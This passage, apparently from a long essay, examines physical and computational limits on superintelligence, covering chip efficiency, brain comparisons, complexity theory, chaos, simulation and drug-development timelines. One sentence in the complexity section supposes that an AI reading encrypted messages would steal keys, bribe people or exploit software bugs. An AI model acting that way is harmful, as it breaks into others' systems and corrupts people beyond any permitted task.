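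Most of the gap comes from how ordinary chips handle electricity. A wire that represents a 1 holds electric charge, and when the chip switches it to 0, it releases the stored energy as heat. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing reversible circuits, this switching energy is about a million times Landauer's bound. A reversible circuit that recovered even part of it could therefore save a lot of energy without coming close to that bound. But the circuit would need extra wires, produce leftover outputs, and need extra steps to undo its intermediate results.

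### The limit of present chip technology

Engineers will probably reach a much nearer limit first. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become while keeping today's basic design, with conventional transistors, irreversible switching, and memory separate from the processor. They considered two main uses of energy.

Chips use energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. To store a bit reliably despite random disturbances from heat, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a well-designed chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance per centimetre (how much charge each centimetre holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years. In current chips,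 sending a single bit across the chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges for all these quantities and got a central estimate of about 200 times the H100's energy efficiency, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of about five in either direction. Their method implies a limit of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, which is also about 200 times the Rubin server's peak. That limit is still about 30,000 times less efficient than the Landauer floor with 10 bits erased per operation.

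At the historical pace, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, and it could well take longer. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that the semiconductor industry's roadmaps project that individual logic gates will become only twice as efficient over a dozen years. They attribute this to the minimum voltage difference that a reliable switch needs, which further miniaturisation can't remove, and they recommend moving to reversible chips. Frank works for Vaire Computing, which is developing such chips, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the projection is the industry's, and Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible designs from their limit.

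Chips could also improve through changes outside the individual gate, such as placing memory closer to the processor. A server could therefore gain more than twofold even if each gate gains only twofold.

### Comparing chips with brains

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that a physical system can do everything a person does on that little power. The number of operations the brain performs per second is much harder to estimate, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do.

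Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how fast a computer would need to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, and thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. One of his methods used Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A 20-watt brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if each useful operation erases at least one bit, it can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but he gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ operations a second.

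Others count more of what happens in a neuron. Sharma explains that counting only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives a low figure. Including the processing in a neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals raises it by orders of magnitude. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses about 10¹⁸. The choice of estimate decides whether the brain or the Rubin server is more efficient:

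| Assumed brain operations per second | Joules per operation at 20 watts | More efficient, at the server's peak | Brains matched by one server's arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | Server, by 12 times | 14,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Brain, by 9 times | 140 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Brain, by 860 times | 1.4 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Brain, by 8,600 times | 0.14 |

On the middle estimates, existing hardware can easily do a brain's worth of arithmetic. But the last column doesn't mean that a server can do the work of 140 people. Carlsmith stresses that a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that nobody may know how to write.

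Some people think the brain is so efficient that there is little room for improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the brain's wiring uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy needed to send its signals. If so, an AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left for a sudden leap beyond it.

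The calculation takes the brain's layout as given and excludes reversible signalling, which in electronic wires would require superconductors. So a much better layout, or a reversible machine, could still beat the brain by a wide margin. A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* adds that energy may be the wrong thing to measure, since a system that does nearly as much per joule as possible can still fall far short by another standard, such as speed. This seems right to me for AI, because brains had to evolve to run on food, whereas a company can plug a data centre into a power station.

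Available power limits how many artificial minds we could run. Sharma calculates that all the power humanity uses, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, could run the equivalent of about 2 billion human brains, which is fewer than the number of people alive. This assumes that chips perform 10¹² operations per joule and that each brain requires 10¹⁶ operations per second. With chips 200 times as efficient, the figure would be 400 billion.

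### Why the limits rarely settle an argument

Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the bounds of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein as fundamental physical limits on superintelligence. They also include the finite precision of measurements and questions that no program can answer. They concede that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

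A limit on resources can rule something out only if we know the minimum it requires, which we sometimes do. For example, breaking a modern cipher by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, on a computer that erases just one bit per key, would take 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The Sun takes nearly 3 × 10²² years to give off that much energy, so no conventional computer will ever do it. But this rules out only one method. A reversible computer could avoid most of the energy use, and someone might find a flaw in the cipher that makes it unnecessary to try every key.

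Nobody knows the minimum number of operations it would take to find a treatment for ageing, so we can't compare that number with what physics allows.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a limit on learning from data. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. On average across the possible worlds these explanations describe, no other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes. No real computer can run AIXI, and even AIXI has to observe the world before it can predict it well. More computing power therefore can't fully replace data that nobody has collected.

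### How much room does physics leave?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural signal, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a human.

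This argument covers the speed of sequential steps, not energy or distance. We can add both by assuming that a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the machine's parts must exchange signals as often per thought as a brain's parts do. In a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a brain, a signal then has a ten-thousandth of a millisecond to cross the machine.

| Speed compared with a human | Power at the Rubin server's efficiency | Power at the Landauer floor, 10 bits per operation | Maximum size of the machine |
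| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 times | 1.7 megawatts | 0.3 watts | 30 metres |
| 1 million times | 170 megawatts | 29 watts | 30 centimetres |
| 1 billion times | 170 gigawatts | 29 kilowatts | 0.3 millimetres |

The first row looks achievable. It would take about 70 Rubin servers, which would fit in one room, though they might not move data fast enough. A million times faster is impossible with present chips, because nobody could cool 170 megawatts in a box 30 centimetres across, but it does not violate any of the bounds. A billion times faster looks impossible for a conventional machine organised like a brain, since something the size of a grain of sand would have to shed 29 kilowatts of heat. A mind that needed much less communication between its parts might avoid this problem.

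Physics leaves a lot of room for faster thinking, but not necessarily as much for better inventions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence will probably refine the known laws of physics without overturning them, and that machines designed under the same laws tend to look alike. In the essay's example, an AI building a fusion power plant would start with known ways of confining hot plasma, run imperfect simulations, and then choose experiments to improve its designs, much as human engineers do, but better.

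The known laws of physics can still allow surprises. Nuclear fission obeys the conservation of energy, yet Rutherford did not foresee it. A machine can also improve enormously while keeping its familiar form, as computer chips have done for decades.

How much a technology can improve depends on how far it is from its physical limit. Any engine that turns heat into work has a maximum efficiency of 1 − T₁/T₂, where T₁ is the temperature of its surroundings and T₂ that of its heat source, both in kelvin. A modern turbine burns gas at about 1,600 degrees Celsius, which limits its efficiency to 84 percent, and the best gas power stations already achieve more than 60 percent. A superintelligence could therefore get at most about a third more electricity from the same fuel at that temperature, but it might make computer chips hundreds of times more efficient while still using conventional transistors.

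## Do hard computations and chaos cap what intelligence can do?

If chips became 200 times as efficient, an AI system could do 200 times as much arithmetic on the same power. That would let it handle 200 times as much data for some problems, but fewer than eight extra items for others. The difference comes from how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, which is the subject of computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science.

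### How the work grows

To find the heaviest of n parcels, we look at each parcel once, so the work grows in proportion to n. If we compare every parcel with every other, the work grows roughly as n². Now suppose we want to fill a van to exactly its weight limit by trying every possible load. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ loads, and every extra parcel doubles the work. Thirty parcels give about a billion loads, and sixty give about a billion billion.

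A computer that is a thousand times faster can try a thousand times as many loads. But ten extra parcels multiply the number of loads by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the faster computer can handle only about ten more parcels. The last column of the table uses a ten-billion-fold speed-up. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms would together multiply effective computing power by that much in a decade if the trends of the past decade continued.

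| Work grows as | With 1,000 times the computing | With 10 billion times the computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 1,000 times as many items | 10 billion times as many |
| n² | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
| n³ | 10 times as many | 2,200 times as many |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more items | 33 more items |

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the work of solving it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. Yes-or-no problems that meet this standard make up the class P. P is part of a class called NP, in which every yes answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in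 NP.

The travelling salesman problem, a famous NP-hard problem, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. There are much better methods than checking them all, but nobody has found one that is fast for every map or proved that none exists. Most researchers suspect that such problems really are hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that the question of whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026.

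### Naam's argument

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue that AI will not race away from us. Chemists, he pointed out, can buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, and they still find molecules hard to simulate. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps that Naam left unstated. Slightly condensed, they are:

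1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the most capable agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even AI systems that surpass us will change the world only a little.

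Naam applied the same idea to AI systems that design their successors. He concluded that, if the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give a successor 100 percent as intelligent.

A spreadsheet that one of Naam's readers made is more helpful. It starts with designers of intelligence 1, who can build an AI of intelligence 2. Suppose the difficulty of building an AI grows as the square of its intelligence, and each generation gets the same time and computing power. The first AI can do twice as much work as its designers, so it can build an AI of intelligence √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. The one after that reaches about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. If the difficulty grows exponentially instead, the series levels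 off at about 3.1.

Gwern points out that both ceilings hold only if nobody adds computing power. With a thousand times as much, the ceiling in the first case rises from 4 to 4,000, but in the second only from 3.1 to about 11. So Naam's conclusion depends on how quickly designing a better mind gets harder. Nobody has measured that, and complexity theorists have proved nothing about it.

### Typical cases and good-enough answers

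Gwern disputes each of the first five steps. Against the first, Gwern argues that an NP-hard problem is hard only if we insist on the exact best answer to every possible case. Many cases people care about are much easier. In 14.5 seconds, one planning program found a solution to a problem with 20 million yes-or-no variables, which can be set in 2 to the power of 20 million ways. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 points.

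If we accept a route that is nearly the shortest, we can handle many more cities. By 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities across the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. They calculated a length that no route could be shorter than and compared their own route with that, so they did not need to know the shortest route.

Most of the work in solving an optimization problem can go into the last fraction of a percent. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, according to Eurasia Review. By June researchers had proved that no other tour could be more than 0.01 percent shorter. They needed until May 2004 to prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest, which did not improve the route for a driver. The whole computation took the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

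These replies refute step 1 as a general claim, but the route example still limits what we should expect from AI. If existing programs already come within 0.05 percent of the best tour, a superintelligence can shorten their tours by at most that much. Gwern notes that shipping companies have thin profit margins, so saving even one or two percent could matter a great deal to them. That's true, but it's only a reason to expect shipping companies to become more profitable, which would not transform the economy.

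For some NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. Cryptographers also choose problems whose typical cases are hard. An AI trying to read an encrypted message would probably do better to steal the key, bribe somebody or exploit a software bug. Gwern lists many such methods that intelligence agencies have used.

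### Speed, workarounds and compounding

Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, meaning how long each step takes on a particular machine. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a million times faster. Gwern uses this point to argue against step 3. The argument succeeds when the work grows as the square or cube of the problem's size, where a million times the speed allows problems 1,000 or 100 times as large. It mostly fails when the work doubles with each added item, because a million times the speed then allows only about 20 more items.

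Someone facing a hard problem can also change it to make it easier. If a warehouse robot navigates badly, the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow instead of improving its vision. People often do this, and a clever AI would presumably do it more. But painting the lines takes the owner's permission and money, so the obstacle becomes practical rather than mathematical.

Gwern responds to steps 4 and 5 by arguing that small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, while the best program of 2016 had a rating of about 3358. That gap gives the program an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8 percent of the time, even though it has not solved chess. Similarly, humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Gwern thinks each extra neuron probably added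 less than the one before, but together they made enough difference for people to reach the Moon.

This shows that step 4 is not a law, but not how large the effects of AI will be. In a chess match, a small difference in skill leads to a clear victory because only skill relative to the opponent matters. A cancer drug has to work on the tumour, and being slightly better than rival drugs may not be enough. Advantages compound only if each gain helps to produce the next, and anyone who predicts that AI will transform the world has to show that this will happen outside contests and markets.

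### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Some limits on computation have been proved mathematically. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But we can often tell whether a particular program will stop, sometimes just by running it.

Other proofs apply only to certain methods. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are whole numbers, a computer can sort them digit by digit without comparing them.

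Most of the barriers in this debate are conjectures, and in October 2026 Claude helped refute two of them, both about how slow certain computations must be. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, which takes about n² steps with the textbook method. The second concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps with the textbook method. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) uses Claude's algorithm to reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

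These gains are tiny. If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM method is 1.7 percent faster for a billion numbers. To be twice as fast, it would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the method's extra steps would probably make it slower at any size we could use.

The way these barriers fell is more worrying for anyone who relies on such conjectures. Researchers had connected dozens of problems by showing how to turn one into another, and had taken this as evidence that they were all hard. The same connections let one new algorithm speed up nearly all of them, so the many failures to solve these problems faster were not independent evidence of hardness. Two leading experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had narrowly missed the method when they tried a similar approach with different algebraic formulas.

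Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a more famous conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the work must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power εn, for some fixed positive ε. The new algorithms need about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent, which eventually falls below 2 to the power εn however small ε is.

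But "eventually" here means only on extremely large inputs. Dias and Lima (2026) found in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that when the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, OpenAI's proof guarantees no improvement over trying every combination for any input that anyone could ever write down. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) studied using Anthropic's version to count solutions when there are as many conditions as variables. The original algorithm beat the best older methods only from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Within four days of its release, Majdoddin had lowered this threshold to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built in the same way can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea.

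Most of the theory built on the hypothesis also survives. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker conjecture from 1990 is consistent with the new algorithms and implies nearly the same limits. For example, if the old hypothesis implied that a problem takes about 2^(n^0.5) steps, the weaker one still rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.499). Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams, another leading researcher, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years.

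A faster way to multiply matrices could matter much more, because AI models spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication. OpenAI's October results included a method whose number of steps grows as n^2.25 for n × n matrices, compared with n³ for the textbook method. But *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice.

### Why better measurements buy so little foresight

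An AI with unlimited computing power could still fail to predict a chaotic system's future, because it can't measure the present exactly and small errors grow exponentially. The scarce resource here is accuracy, rather than computing power as in the van-loading problem.

Suppose a steel ball bounces between round pins, as in pinball. The pins are 9 centimetres apart, and the radii of ball and pin add up to 2 centimetres. If the ball is off course by a small distance of d centimetres, it hits the pin where the surface faces a slightly different direction. In a nearly head-on collision, that difference is d/2 radians, and the bounce doubles it, so the ball's direction changes by d radians. Over the next 9 centimetres the ball drifts by another 9d, which brings the error to 10d, so each bounce multiplies the error by ten.

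| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 1 centimetre |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 4 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 8 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres, roughly the quantum limit | 15 |

Each extra bounce requires measurements ten times as accurate. The last row comes from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the speed of the ball exactly. If the ball moves at a metre a second, 15 bounces take less than a second and a half. After those 15 bounces, no intelligence could predict where the ball will be, even with perfect instruments and a perfect model of the table.

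Weather is also chaotic, but it changes more slowly. Detailed forecasts are useful for about ten days, after which the historical average for the place and season does better. If errors doubled every two days, extending forecasts by another ten days would require measurements 32 times as accurate. Extending real forecasts is harder, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems.

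We can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when we can't predict its path. For example, we can predict that Paris will be wetter than Cairo next year, but not whether it will rain in Paris on a given day. A superintelligence might find many more such patterns. Some systems, though, can switch between several kinds of behaviour, and if small disturbances decide which one comes next, their long-run averages are unpredictable too.

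It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but researchers don't know whether small disturbances in them usually grow until they change what a person does. If they do, an AI could not predict exactly what someone will say next week. It could still persuade that person, just as a good salesman can persuade a customer without knowing in advance what the customer will say.

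### Controlling what we cannot predict

The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have promised in a lecture on the weather, around 1950, that we would predict every stable process and control every unstable one. Gwern quotes this in reply to Naam, and the reply works for many machines. If a player could nudge the steel ball after every bounce, an error of a millimetre would grow only to a centimetre before the next correction, so the player would never need to see more than one bounce ahead. People balance brooms on their hands in the same way, by making frequent small corrections.

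This kind of control requires measuring the system often, responding before the error grows too large, and pushing hard enough to correct it. We can do none of these well with the weather, and more than seventy years later nobody can steer a storm. A tiny push to a chaotic system can eventually have an enormous effect, but to choose the effect we would have to predict what happens with and without the push, which chaos prevents. Control is even harder when someone else is pushing back, as in a war or a market.

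We can often do without either prediction or control. A farmer who stores grain and insures the crop does not need to know next summer's weather. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but a sensible planner would avoid such plans anyway.

### How far can simulation replace measurement?

Chemists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter, so in principle an AI could work out the properties of a new material without making it. But to describe N electrons exactly on a grid with K points in each direction, a computer must store about K³ᴺ numbers, because the position of each electron affects all the others. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, with only ten points in each direction, that is 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

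Physicists therefore use approximations, for example to calculate a material's band gap. This is the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines properties such as the colour of an LED. A simple method called LDA often gives less than half the true band gap, and the computation it needs grows as N³ for N electrons. For a better method, GW, it grows as N⁴. If LDA took a minute for 100 electrons and GW took 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons LDA would take about two years and GW 19,000 years. Even a refined version of GW has missed the band gap of diamond by about 8 percent.

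Nobody has proved that today's approximations are close to the best possible, so the conclusion some physicists draw, that no AI could calculate such properties reliably without experiments, goes too far. The K³ᴺ figure is what one method requires, much as the number of possible tours in the travelling salesman problem is what checking every tour requires. Quantum computers, which store information in the same kind of combined states that electrons form, may avoid that requirement for many materials, but engineers have yet to build one large enough.

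Naam's examples included protein folding, which has since turned out to be much easier than it looked. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them, without simulating every atom. But it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured, and it also compared evolutionarily related proteins. So AlphaFold replaced new measurements largely by making better use of old ones, and this works less well for materials unlike any that people have studied. A model that learns from LDA calculations instead of experiments will tend to repeat LDA's mistakes.

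How accurate a simulation must be depends on its use. Suppose that one material in a thousand is good, and that a simulation passes 90 percent of the good ones and 1 percent of the bad. Of 10,000 candidates, about 109 would pass, including 9 good ones. The laboratory would have to test only those 109 instead of all 10,000, even though most of them are bad. Liu and colleagues used calculations this way to cut 100 battery recipes to three.

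A plan that has to work the first time would usually fail at the same error rates. If a design depends on 20 predictions, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all of them will be right only 12 percent of the time. A molecular factory whose parts nobody had tested separately would be such a design. Better simulations would help, but each prediction would have to be 96.6 percent reliable for all 20 to have an even chance of being right.

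Simulations also describe idealised materials, while a real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects that affect its band gap. Even someone who could solve the equations exactly would first have to measure the piece to know which equations to solve.

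## Which steps cannot be sped up by thinking faster?

An engineer can measure the impurities in a piece of silicon in an afternoon, but finding out whether a drug prevents dementia takes years, because researchers have to wait to see which volunteers develop it. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have to wait just as long, unless it found a shorter experiment that gave the same answer.

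### How much a faster mind can speed up a project

Even in a ten-year project where people spend eight years thinking and only two waiting for experiments, instant thinking would make the whole five times faster and no more. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If thinking takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

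1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 percent | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 80 percent | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95 percent | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer experiments. If each experiment takes three months and they must be run one after another, a team that needs ten would wait two and a half years, while a team that chose its experiments well enough to need only three would wait nine months.

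### Cells, materials and patients

Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing one cell into a billion, roughly a gram of tissue, takes 30 doublings, or about a month. The bacterium *E. coli* can produce a billion cells in ten hours, but we can't learn much about human neurons from studying it.

Engineers can sometimes make a material age faster by heating it. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 degrees Celsius, so packaging that has to last ten years at 25 degrees ages about as much in 15 months at 55 degrees. Solar panel makers keep sample panels at 85 degrees and 85 percent humidity for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, before selling the design with a 25-year guarantee. But heat can cause damage that would never occur in normal use, and heat tests can miss damage caused by sunlight and frost. Engineers check which tests are reliable by comparing the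 results with products that have aged naturally. An AI might do this comparison better, but only for materials that have already spent many years outdoors.

Doctors take similar shortcuts, such as measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that such heartbeats led to sudden death. In a trial that counted deaths, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

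### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known attempt to work out how much such delays would limit a very capable AI. Amodei, a former biology researcher who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which doesn't help without spare planes.

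He names five things that could play the part of the planes:

- The outside world runs at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some data do not exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some quick methods.
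- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Amodei thinks that AI would gradually find ways around most of these bottlenecks, for example by inventing a cell experiment to replace an animal one. He forecasts that AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That would include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150.

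Amodei's argument rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he credits with more than half of all progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because the same few people tend to make them. This is weak evidence, since a successful laboratory also attracts money and good students. The history of CRISPR is better evidence. Biologists first noticed its repeated DNA sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use the system to edit genes. Some first proposed around 2005 that the sequences help bacteria fight viruses, after comparing DNA sequences on computers. A better thinker might have worked this out sooner, but not before other researchers had read the DNA of enough viruses.

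Amodei's forecast requires clinical testing to become about ten times faster, in addition to a faster supply of discoveries. He accepts that researchers would need "a few tries" at each hard problem, and he assumes about a year to take a drug through trials. The five to ten years in his forecast would allow five to ten tries in a row at that pace, but only one at today's pace of about ten years per drug.

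One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's view that even smarter AI would add little, though he does expect AI to avoid many of the bottlenecks eventually.

Biologists' tools have improved enormously since 1950, but so far they have not been enough to make drug research more productive. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold after inflation over that period, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of methods for testing drugs without animals. Some of the decline comes from factors such as stricter safety rules and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs, so it doesn't show that better scientists would also fail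 to raise productivity.

### From molecule to medicine

Most new drugs go through the stages below. The clinical figures are averages that the American trade association BIO compiled for 2011 to 2020. The first row comes from Jean-Philippe Vert, head of the AI company Bioptimus, in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Share that go on |
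| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers choose a target in the body and find a molecule that acts on it | 5 to 7 years, now under 2 with AI | Varies widely |
| Phase I | A small group takes the drug to test safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52 percent |
| Phase II | Patients take it, to see whether it works | 3.6 years | 29 percent |
| Phase III | A larger trial compares it with a placebo or existing treatment | 3.3 years | 58 percent |
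| Review | A regulator decides whether to allow it | 1.3 years | 91 percent |

About 8 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market (the product of the last column), and the clinical stages add up to 10.5 years. More recent figures for the total are similar. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years in 2025. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

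AI has already shortened the first stage of drug development. Scientists at seven of the largest drug companies, including Novartis and Eli Lilly, said AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and get them into trials by up to half (Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). The AI company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to choose each of 22 drug candidates, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

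By Amdahl's formula, faster drug discovery shortens development less than it seems to. If discovery takes six years and the clinical stages take ten, cutting discovery to two years reduces the total from 16 years to 12. Instant discovery would reduce it to ten.

The rise in clinical time in 2025 is weak evidence about AI's effect, though. A drug that completed a ten-year process in 2025 entered its first trial in about 2015, so any effect of today's models on the whole process will take years to appear in such figures.

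### Designing proteins on a computer

In November 2026 OpenAI published results showing how much of the discovery stage AI can now do without trial and error. Its researchers gave a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, the structures of five proteins involved in disease and marked where a new, smaller protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised program then proposed their amino acid sequences, and other programs helped pick which designs to make.

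The research company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35, or 10.9 percent, bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 designs bound to IL-17A, 8 to VEGF-A, 5 to PD-L1, 3 to IL-7Rα and 1 to TrkA. At the average rate, a laboratory that tests 26 designs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. If Onava tested equal numbers for each target, a laboratory would need to test about 190 designs to have the same chance for TrkA. Either number fits into a single batch. As recently as 2022, a leading method required testing 15,000 or more designs per target.

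GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a working protein. When it redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, 128 of 182 versions bound. For new binders, however, the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program, reported higher success rates than GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says that predicting a complete protein structure remains a weakness. Some outside scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Infobae reports some evidence against this. For one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

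To become a medicine, a protein that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, last long enough to work and avoid provoking the immune system. Blocking the target must also help the patient, and this is where most drugs fail. Doctors already prescribe drugs against IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1, so for those three targets other people had already done the slowest part, which was showing in patients that blocking them helps.

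### What better candidates could save

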